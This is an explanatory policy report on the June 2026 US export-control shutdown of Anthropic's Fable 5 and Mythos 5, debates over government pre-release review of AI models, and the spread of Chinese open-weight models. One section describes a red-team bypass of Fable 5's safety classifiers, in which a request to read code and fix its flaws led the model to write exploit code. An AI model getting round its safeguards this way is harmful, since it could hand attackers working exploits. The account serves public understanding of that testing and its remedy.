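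Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying system, on 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic had the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms test the safeguards before release.

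At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. BIS had used the same instrument against Nvidia the year before. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could use either model, whether in the United States or abroad. HSF Kramer reports that the department gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

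Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter. It let certain trusted partners and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The partners were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the version with the stronger safeguards, remained unavailable. On 30 June the department lifted all the controls, and Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026) in Fortune.

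### Two accounts of the flaw

Both sides agree that the dispute was set off when Amazon researchers found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past some of its safeguards and the government heard about it, but they disagree about how much the bypass mattered.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), presents both the government's account, given by Sacks, and the company's. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the bypass, and the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said that Anthropic refused and that the export control was a last resort. He described the result of the bypass as close to a working cyber weapon and accused the company of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. Amazon's role lends Sacks's account some weight. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic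 and sells it computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate.

Anthropic responded on the evening of the shutdown with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. According to the company, these flaws were minor and already known, and other public models could find them too. It also said nobody had found a "universal" bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. The company added that if officials recalled every model with a narrow weakness, no developer could release anything.

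Anthropic published a fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), on 30 June, after going through the Amazon report with officials. It says that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement had left out. The paper also reports that every model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If so, the shutdown denied foreign attackers nothing in this case that they could not get from a Chinese supplier.

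Anthropic ran those comparisons itself and had a great deal of revenue at stake, but they are specific enough for outsiders to repeat, and the government has published no evidence of its own. The remedy was also modest. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and accepted that it would also block harmless coding requests more often. The public record favours the company on how serious the flaw was, but it is thinner on how the company behaved, because neither statement directly answers Sacks's claim that Anthropic had refused an earlier request to act.

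Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. Earlier in the year the Defense Department had tried to label the company a "supply chain risk" after it resisted terms that would have let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic objected to fully automated killing and mass domestic surveillance. When the June letter became public, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Rozenshtein also notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities. That looks like a grudge, although an official could answer that Amazon's report concerned only one model.

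### Is remote use of a model an export?

When someone in Toronto uses Fable 5, their request goes to Anthropic's servers and an answer comes back, but the model's weights don't move. The legality of the June letter depends on whether Anthropic has exported anything in this exchange.

Export law applies most easily to weights, because somebody can copy them and carry them abroad. But a control on weights alone would not have affected the customer in Toronto. In Rozenshtein's reading, it would mainly have affected Anthropic employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, and the company may have needed some of them to fix the flaw.

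A model's answers are harder to classify. The export regulations cover information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and a chatbot can supply such information to someone without access to the weights. An analysis in Just Security describes a user in a restricted country trying to get an American model to write code for a missile guidance system. This reasoning supports filtering dangerous answers, but it supports banning all foreign use only if the filters fail, and whether they did was in dispute.

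Lutnick's letter went further and treated access to the running model as a controlled release in itself. That contradicts the bureau's older advice that remote use is not an export. Mayer Brown traces that advice to three opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on the bureau's website. The letter also relied on a power that the House had tried to create in January 2026 by passing the Remote Access Security Act.

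The department cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule that lets BIS require a licence for items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the second ground some factual basis. It is still an odd basis for a requirement that also covered Canadians and Japanese, and the firm knows of no precedent for using it this way. The department also did not name any controlled item that the models were needed to make or use, although the legal definition of "technology" requires one.

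Legion, a legal software company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The withdrawal on 30 June made the dispute much less urgent but did not settle the legal theory behind the letter. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, wants more such cases. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5* quotes Ball's argument that courts should give weight to the fact that the product is a language model, which would bring in the constitutional protection of speech. Ball would rather regulate the laboratories as organisations than license their models one at a time.

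HSF Kramer advises companies that depend on American models to plan for losing them suddenly. It also noticed that Anthropic had changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on users' citizenship. A company that knows its users' nationality could obey a similar order without cutting off Americans, which would make such an order less disruptive at home and more tempting to issue.

### How the review has worked since

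OpenAI released the next major model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter. It limited access to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company had planned an open launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that officials had asked for the change. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

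In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that voluntary review became licensing in all but name at this point, and that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI could legally have refused, but a company that refuses now risks a letter that takes its product off the market within hours. The delay in this case was short, with twelve days between the limited preview and the approval.

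The rules are secret. An official confirmed on 3 August that the administration had finished the framework and would discuss it with companies the next day, but gave no details (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). It was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether a participating developer may also share models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose testers had examined Fable 5 before its release.

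Secrecy makes favouritism hard to rule out. Conner imagines an administration that names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has reported such a case, but under the present arrangement one could happen without the public finding out.

The review may also be too weak to be effective. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for members of Congress, warned that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if a major developer doesn't take part, if agencies define covered models narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find a model's dangers. It also noted that a government store of sensitive information about every leading model would attract hackers.

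Commerce's testing centre has an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. An Associated Press report, published in Spanish by América TeVé as *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, describes how one director was dismissed within days, a successor left after a few months, and the centre abruptly stopped publishing reports on AI systems. The White House recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics expect this to politicise the findings, while other observers think it could bring the centre more money.

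Trump himself has moved back towards self-regulation. On 29 September he and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Three months earlier, his Commerce Department had forced one of those companies to withdraw its main product. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists what the companies promised: internal controls on dangerous abilities, a company team and an outside auditor to check those controls, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* observed that they did not agree on a common auditor or a single method of testing. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

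### The case for a government gate

On 10 November Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would replace this arrangement with a legal requirement. Developers of the most powerful models would have to give the NSA access before release, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

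Gottheimer's main argument is that outside evaluators help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. To judge whether a model would help an enemy attack a power grid, a tester needs to know how enemies attack power grids, and much of that knowledge is classified. Developers also have commercial reasons to release quickly. A public launch gives adversaries access too, and a review after release cannot undo what they have already learned. This applies most strongly to open-weight models, because nobody can recall the copies.

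Supporters of a gate inside the administration have been less consistent. Lutnick signed the June letter but favours selling chips to China. Sacks, whose reported objections helped stop the stronger draft order in May, defended the June shutdown a few weeks later. These positions are compatible if he opposes standing rules but accepts emergency measures, an approach that gives officials the most discretion and companies the least warning.

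The NSA may well be the most competent tester of frontier models, but it is a poor choice as the only one. It collects foreign intelligence by breaking into foreign systems, so as gatekeeper it would be judging tools that it has reason to want for itself. HSF Kramer describes the government's approach as an effort to secure unrestricted use of AI for itself while limiting what businesses and governments abroad can have. Three days after the June order, Trump directed the security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff.

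### The case for spreading American models

Mark Jamison (2026), writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* that Washington should worry much less about foreign users. He points out that American software and internet companies set world standards because people everywhere wanted their products. He thinks scale matters even more in AI, because each additional user brings data and feedback, and other companies build tools around the leading system. A government that turns foreign customers away loses these benefits, and the customers buy from somebody else.

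His aim resembles Lutnick's plan for chips, and he uses the same language of addiction, but he applies the idea to the whole world. He makes exceptions for capabilities with clear military uses and for adversarial governments. He accepts that export restrictions can work for a while, but objects that they create rival suppliers who stay in business after the restrictions end.

Jamison cites a Chinese model released in June to show how quickly rivals appear. It may match Mythos on cybersecurity, and its developer reportedly trained it on Chinese chips. Both claims are uncertain. If they are accurate, they also weaken his argument slightly, because China would be a more serious adversary and the exceptions he allows would have to be broader.

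Those exceptions can work when a company sells access through its own servers, but not when it publishes a model's weights. Jamison's argument therefore supports selling Fable 5 worldwide more clearly than publishing its weights, and advocates of American open models need a further argument.

The June shutdown gives supporters of American open models an argument. A letter from Washington cannot take an open model away from a bank in Seoul that runs it on its own machines. If no American company offers a good open model, a bank that wants this assurance will probably choose a Chinese one. The White House's 2025 action plan and Hsu at the Hudson Institute also favour American open models. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds the domestic argument that open models may be the greatest long-term competitive challenge to closed companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and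 so a check on their power.

But open release gives Washington weaker influence. The same bank can modify the model, keep its data to itself and later move to a Chinese alternative. American developers do not automatically get the feedback that Jamison expects. The United States keeps some influence because engineers abroad know American tools and build on American formats. That could be worth a lot, especially if they would otherwise learn Chinese ones.

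Officials who want to restrict access to frontier models and officials who want open models have not yet had to confront each other directly, because the most dangerous American models have all been closed. Executive Order 14409 makes no separate provision for open weights. If an American developer wanted to publish the weights of a model as capable as Mythos 5, the government would have to either allow the release or stop it. It could not repeat the June compromise of a limited release to trusted partners followed by a wider one. Conner wants Congress to require in advance that any restriction on an open-weight model be disclosed and open to challenge in court.

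### Binding rules, with limits on the government

Amodei had already called for government power to block models when the government used that power on his company. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published days before the June letter, he compared frontier models to airliners, which must pass technical tests before they fly. Qualified third parties would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three. If a model posed unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse its release.

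Under the plan, officials could also use the power only for those four dangers, and the law would have to protect against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the framework it published with the essay, warns against overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power. So when the company complained on 12 June that the government had not followed a fair and transparent process, it was applying a standard it had already proposed. Its critics could reply that it was objecting to regulation after asking for a strong regulator.

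On 30 November Amodei published a longer outline of possible legislation, summarised in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Companies would have to assess risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally. Independent evaluators would work inside the laboratories with the same access as employees. Developers would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. They might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor, which could otherwise make development too fast for people to check. Amodei rejects a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first. He says Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

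Critics attack this from both sides. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and Senator Bernie Sanders want to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the outline as a minimum but finds even the best practices at Anthropic "woefully inadequate". After an earlier essay by Amodei, The American Conservative argued that a cartel was forming, because newcomers cannot afford compliance as established companies can. It also questioned how independent the evaluators would be, noting that one of them, METR, has received money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic.

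The cartel argument is weaker against a rule with a high computing threshold, because most newcomers would never reach it. The argument is stronger when it concerns companies that want to publish frontier-scale open models. They would bear the same testing costs as Anthropic but earn less from each user, and no regulator could accept their promise to fix problems after release.

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, would extend the tests to Chinese models. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes that a neutral technical body write standards for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of control, and that authorised auditors certify models against them. American law would cover foreign open models by allowing the sites and cloud companies that distribute them, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, to host only certified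 ones. China might adopt a similar regime or rely on the American one. The two governments could begin talks by exchanging information about risks and how to test for them.

The proposals differ most in who does the testing and in what the government may not do.

| Scheme | Who tests | Power to stop a release | Limits on officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | NSA and other agencies | None in the order; export letters in practice | Clause against mandatory licensing |
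| American AI Security Act | NSA | Release depends on following its recommendations | Deadlines of 30 to 60 days |
| Amodei's June plan | Qualified third parties | Government may block or reverse | Four named risks; safeguards against favouritism |
| MacCarthy's plan | Authorised auditors | Distributors may not host uncertified foreign open models | Neutral standards, the same for every country |

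MacCarthy's scheme depends most on cooperation, since Chinese developers would have to submit models to a process that Americans largely designed. Certification would also do little to stop a determined criminal, because anyone can copy weights from a site outside the United States. It would govern what American companies use openly, which may be enough for the companies that account for most ordinary use.

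Any binding version needs either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects that an AI bill could get the 60 Senate votes needed to come to a vote, but doubts that a strong one could get the 67 needed to override a veto.

### Chinese open-weight models in American companies

MacCarthy's proposal addresses a problem that the other schemes mostly leave aside. American restrictions on access apply to American developers, but many American companies already run Chinese models. MacCarthy lists Airbnb, which reportedly uses Alibaba's Qwen for a customer service application, along with the search company Perplexity, the coding tool Cursor, the delivery company DoorDash and the legal software firm Harvey. According to the analyst Paul Kedrosky, Chinese open models account for more than a third of enterprise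 use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models through one connection.

That share probably overstates the use of Chinese models in the economy as a whole, because OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around and its figures leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. In 2025 a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave a higher number, an "80% chance" that American startups were using a Chinese open model, but that was an investor's impression, not a survey. Together these figures show that Chinese models are common where price and the freedom to modify matter most, but they do not give a reliable national total.

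Federal restrictions so far apply to the government's own use. The Defense Department and some other agencies ban Chinese models from their systems, and several state attorneys general have asked Congress to extend the ban to all government devices, as it did with TikTok. Gottheimer and Nick LaLota, a New York Republican, introduced the CHINA FIREWALL Act on 1 October. It would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them.

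The second part of that bill would reach much further than the first. A software company that sells to both a federal agency and private customers would have to remove the Chinese model from its product or maintain two versions. Many would remove it, so a rule about government purchasing could reduce private companies' use of Chinese models without formally banning it.

Two House committees are investigating the national security and cybersecurity risks of Chinese models, and the State Department has told American embassies to warn other countries about them. Industry complaints that Chinese developers copied American systems through distillation have added to the hostility. The analyst Paul Triolo has listed several ways the president could go further, including purchasing rules, supply-chain restrictions, a ban in critical infrastructure and a national emergency order.

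The case for restricting Chinese models rests partly on data security, which is a real concern with a Chinese app or a model hosted in China. An open model running on a company's own servers does not by itself send anything to its developer, but the developer could have trained it to write insecure code in certain circumstances or to slant its answers on certain subjects, and ordinary testing might not reveal this. Advocates of restriction also worry about weak safeguards, since a model that helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons is dangerous wherever it comes from. Dependence is a further risk, because if American startups build on Chinese models and Beijing later stops publishing new ones, the startups will have to rebuild on something else.

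These reasons are stronger for some users than for others. A defence ministry or a power company has good grounds to avoid software whose training it cannot inspect. A holiday-rental company that uses a cheap model to sort customer complaints has much less to fear, but a general ban would restrict both equally.

Opponents of a ban begin with that cost. Kedrosky expects it to disrupt business operations and raise expenses, and startups would suffer most. MacCarthy suspects that protecting American AI companies from cheaper competitors is part of the ban's appeal, as it was with the high tariffs on Chinese electric cars. He also doubts that the United States could persuade its allies to join in, as it did against Huawei's telecommunications equipment. Since June, foreign governments have known that they can lose access to American models overnight, for reasons Washington need not disclose,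 which gives them good reason to keep a Chinese alternative.

Requiring software vendors to tell customers which model a product runs on would be a milder step, and such a rule was under consideration in November 2026. A hospital could then refuse a Chinese model even if a games company accepted one. At present a buyer may not know, because a vendor can adapt an open model and sell it under its own name. Disclosure would not make a compromised model less dangerous, and some vendors would drop Chinese models simply to avoid the label. But it would produce reliable figures on how many American companies use them, which both sides of the argument lack.

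## Why China releases its models openly

American companies can use Chinese models so freely because DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai (also called Zhipu) and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, publish their models' weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private. The Chinese companies began publishing weights mainly for business reasons, and their government has since made the open models part of its diplomacy.

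### The business case for giving a model away

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked the model third in the world, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Within days Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it lacked the computing power to serve them. On 27 July it published the model's weights, as it had promised at the launch.

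Serving a model takes chips in proportion to the number of users, for as long as they use it. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a paper from the Takshashila Institution in India, states that a mass-market service can need ten to a hundred times as many chips as training did. A Chinese laboratory may therefore have enough chips to train an excellent model but not enough to serve it worldwide.

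Once a model's weights are public, cloud companies outside China can run it on chips they already own. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) quotes Chan, who testified to Congress in April, as saying "you basically unlock all that extra compute capacity" that other people have paid for. Many of those companies are American or European and can legally buy Nvidia's best chips, so the export controls do little to stop them from spreading a Chinese model.

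Moonshot gives up some income this way, but it still sells subscriptions and access through its own servers. K3's licence also requires large-scale commercial users to pay (ChinaTechNews, *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race*, 2026). Chinese laboratories earn little at home from text and chatbot services and depend increasingly on revenue from abroad, according to conversations at Shanghai's World AI Conference that month (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026).

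Z.ai has been frank about what it gains from releasing its models openly. It kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but switched to open release after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and quickly became famous. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes Li Zixuan, one of Z.ai's directors: "You need to expand the cake first and then take a bite of it." Li also said that Z.ai could not enter the American market with a closed model, because "people just don't accept your API". Customers who distrust a Chinese company's servers can still run its open model on their own servers.

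Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, argued the opposite in March 2024. He thought that publishing the weights of a leading model would very likely be irrational, and that "the laggards" might do it to stir things up. By August 2025 Moonshot had published Kimi K2, and Yang said that openness did not improve the underlying model but did bring customers. His example was a start-up that trains a specialised legal assistant on top of K2. The two statements can be reconciled, because Moonshot was behind the leaders when it opened its models.

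Alibaba releases its Qwen models openly to bring customers to its cloud business. Developers who build on a free Qwen model need servers to run it, which Alibaba rents out. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that companies that own everything from data centres to applications can profit from open source, while firms that only develop models struggle to do so. Alibaba's cloud revenue rose 34% in the year to the September 2025 quarter, and Kotasthane and colleagues attribute much of that growth to developers using Qwen. Cloud revenue was also rising fast at American companies, so it is uncertain how much Qwen contributed.

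Kotasthane and colleagues argue that chip shortages are at most a secondary reason for openness. Alibaba has China's largest stock of AI chips and has released more open models than anyone, while smaller start-ups often tried to charge for access first. If scarcity were the main cause, they reason, the pattern would be the reverse. Kotasthane and colleagues also point to idle capacity at Chinese cloud providers. Their evidence shows that a company can have good reasons to publish without being short of chips, but the shortage may still matter to Moonshot, which was turning customers away in July. Chan's view that scarcity makes openness more attractive without fully explaining it fits both Alibaba and Moonshot.

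Open release also saves the laboratories money, because each can study and build on what the others publish. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, compares this to a study group and says Chinese companies share because they "cannot win on a closed-source basis". Their models only need to be good enough for most commercial work to force down American prices. Xinhua put K3's price at a third of Claude Fable 5's.

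Giving a model away is easier when it was cheap to make. DeepSeek reported that R1 cost $294,000 to train on 512 Nvidia chips, not counting the cost of V3, the base model it was built on. Some Chinese laboratories may have lowered their costs further by distilling American models. In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that any advantage from secrecy is temporary and that open source is "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" that earns a company respect.

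### Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai

On 17 July 2026, as K3 was making headlines, Xi Jinping addressed the World AI Conference in person for the first time. According to the official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), he urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". He immediately added that AI must be "secure and controllable", with laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep it under human control. He then asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI", a phrase plainly aimed at Washington.

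Some newspapers took Xi's AI speech as a promise that China would keep publishing its best models, but people who study Chinese policy language were more cautious. In *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, Sheehan (2026) noted that the line on open source repeated one from China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. He had expected a fully committed leadership to endorse open source more strongly, since open models are China's best offer to the countries Xi was addressing. He also read the old saying Xi quoted at the end, "A man of wisdom adapts to changes", as a hint that the policy could change with the technology.

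Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, traces the phrase "open source and openness" to China's 2017 AI plan, written before large language models existed. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *AI Under Heaven* adds that state media have also used it for sharing chip designs, so Beijing could withhold frontier models without abandoning the slogan. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. The Commerce Ministry's draft export controls, published three months later, support this reading.

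Xi also promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years, AI cooperation centres with regional bodies such as the African Union, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. Sheehan suspects China will do less than it did under the Belt and Road Initiative, its overseas infrastructure programme, because the government has less money to spend.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

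The day before Xi spoke, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Brazil and Serbia, but no major Western democracy. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

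WAICO is an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists wider access to AI technologies and services among WAICO's stated aims. ASPI, citing the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, says WAICO is also meant to help developing countries build their own AI capacity, create an open-source ecosystem and share methods of governing AI.

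Cheung and Wang compare WAICO to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China created a decade earlier to lend to developing countries. A development bank has to negotiate each loan before anyone benefits, whereas WAICO's members could already download China's open models, the most valuable thing it has to offer. This makes the organisation attractive, but it also means that membership has to add something else. That would probably be training, technical help and computing power, and China's promises so far are more detailed on training than on the other two.

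The United Nations held its first global dialogue on AI governance in Geneva ten days earlier, and Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed a fund to give poorer countries skills, data and affordable computing power. Guterres nevertheless attended the signing in Shanghai and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Graylin, who visited the conference, thinks China intends WAICO as a rival to the UN's efforts, though its programme overlaps with them enough that the two could work together. He recommends that Western governments ask for observer status at WAICO.

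### How far Chinese models have spread

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) followed about 1,500 leading open models and found that Chinese ones overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened their lead. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main website for sharing open models, found that Chinese models made up 41% of its downloads over the past year, more than any other country's. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Alibaba's models had passed 3 billion downloads worldwide in six months, while Google's had 418 million in 2026 and Meta's had 227 million.

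Download figures exaggerate the number of users, because one company's automated systems may fetch the same model many times. Counts of modified versions are a better sign that developers are building on a model, but they differ by source. Alibaba says Qwen has more than 300,000. Hugging Face counted 151,448 on its own site, according to Constellation Research (2026). Alibaba may be including other platforms. Even the lower count is 2.6 times Meta's total.

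Chinese open models rose from 1.2% of worldwide use on OpenRouter in late 2024 to nearly 30% a year later. OpenRouter traffic measures actual use, but only among developers who compare models.

Several governments have gone further and paid for national models built on Chinese ones. In March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0, then the country's largest model, with money from Geniac, a government AI programme. Outsiders found from its configuration files that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. Geniac also funded a model that the laboratory Abeja built on Qwen (Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*). Singapore's government-backed programme chose Qwen for its regional model, Sea-Lion, and Malaysia announced in 2025 that its sovereign AI system would run on DeepSeek.

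These countries have no frontier laboratories. Starting from a Chinese model saves them most of the cost of training, and they can adapt the model to their own languages and keep it on their own machines. Indian start-ups are also switching to Chinese models, and one investor told Nikkei Asia that this cut their costs by "an order of magnitude".

A retrained model can also keep the political limits set by its original developer. *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, an early study of the Japanese market, found that some Japanese companies' retrained versions of Chinese models still gave answers that were politically correct by Beijing's standards. The study covers only some derivatives, and a developer who knows about the problem can try to train it out. Taiwan has preferred to avoid the problem by building a model on local data.

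Users may also lose interest if Chinese models stop being competitive. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) reported that Z.ai had allegedly delayed releases because it lacked chips after Washington tightened its rules on remote access.

### Openness as an answer to American controls

Chinese scholars present all this as the alternative to securitization. Xiao, the Tsinghua scholar who warned in April against "excessive securitisation", argued that American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic were becoming "gatekeepers of frontier AI capabilities" and feared that "security narratives" would become "tools of exclusion". In Xiao's view, security policy increasingly determines who may use the technology and on what terms, and developing countries suffer most because they must accept the rules of someone else's system or spend years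 building their own. The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 in June gave foreign users a good reason to agree. The argument would apply equally to Chinese restrictions, though Xiao wrote before Beijing had proposed any on models.

*Two Visions of Global Governance in the Age of AI* (Zhang, 2026) draws a similar contrast between an American approach that begins with security and a Chinese one that begins with development. Zhang adds that both approaches serve national interests and that Beijing also cares about control.

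Some Chinese experts also defend open weights on security grounds. Gu Lingyun, who teaches at Peking University, told a roundtable at China's Supreme People's Court in May that open weights were "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty". A ministry or army that holds a model's weights can keep using the model if the supplier cuts off access, and can run it offline on classified data. Published weights also let Chinese chipmakers tune their hardware to popular models, which helps them compete with Nvidia.

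Sceptics see the same openness as a way to gain influence, and some Chinese sources support this view. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, wrote in June that countries which receive Chinese models as a public good will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it". Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, sees a rare opportunity for Beijing to "cultivate global dependency on the Chinese stack". But she wants to see a broader membership before she believes WAICO is gaining ground. Homeland Security Newswire adds that an institution able to spread a resource "can also meter it".

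But Rakuten would keep its copy of DeepSeek V3 even if Beijing stopped foreign releases, so China's leverage would come from the next model and from the cloud services, technical support and standards that users had come to rely on. Beijing has much less leverage over a country that only downloads weights than over one that also runs its public services on Alibaba's cloud. The sceptics are probably right that some officials hope for this leverage, but open weights are an inefficient way to get it.

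### State policy or the companies' own choice

The companies seem to have moved first. Baidu and Moonshot shifted from mostly closed to open release between February and July 2025, after R1's success, according to Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"*. Kotasthane and colleagues found no evidence that the party-state was involved in DeepSeek's breakthrough. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed and Alibaba has withheld some of its own, which would be strange if Beijing had ordered openness. Laboratory leaders in Shanghai told Graylin that the government had not pressed them to close their weights either, and he judged their openness to be "driven more by commercial than political considerations". The leaders had an obvious interest in saying so to a foreign visitor, but Z.ai's and Moonshot's changes of mind fit their account.

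The state still made it easier for companies to release their models openly. Provincial governments offer vouchers that cover 20% to 50% of the cloud computing cost of training a model, and public funds invest in AI start-ups. By early 2026 companies had registered 820 language models with China's internet regulator, and the market was so crowded that it was hard to charge much for one. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, and Graylin says its valuation partly reflects an expectation of state support. It therefore has less need than Moonshot to charge for its models.

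In a March 2026 staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, Ngor Luong called the open strategy "a coherent doctrine" and rejected the idea that it was a second-best response to chip controls. That description fits how officials have treated open models since 2025 better than it fits how the companies came to publish them. Kotasthane and colleagues suggest that Beijing may have recognised the political value of a trend it did not start, and then amplified it.

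Beijing can also stop open releases. Webster points out that the government could have prevented DeepSeek, Z.ai or Moonshot from publishing their latest models, so officials must have considered the risks acceptable. After the Commerce Ministry released its draft in October, Thorbecke wrote in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is not shutting off the flow of models "but is making clear that it can".

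## The case in Beijing for keeping AI technology at home

The draft export controls of October 2026 followed almost a year in which Chinese officials tried to stop AI companies from moving abroad with technology developed in China. These efforts were prompted by the case of Manus, an AI agent, meaning a program that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. Rong Zhihui (荣, 2026) recounts the case in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the magazine South Reviews. Manus attracted wide attention in the spring of 2025, and that summer its owners moved the headquarters and core staff to Singapore. In December Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion, and within two weeks Chinese ministries opened a joint investigation. In April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, prohibited the purchase and ordered the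 parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it was independent again.

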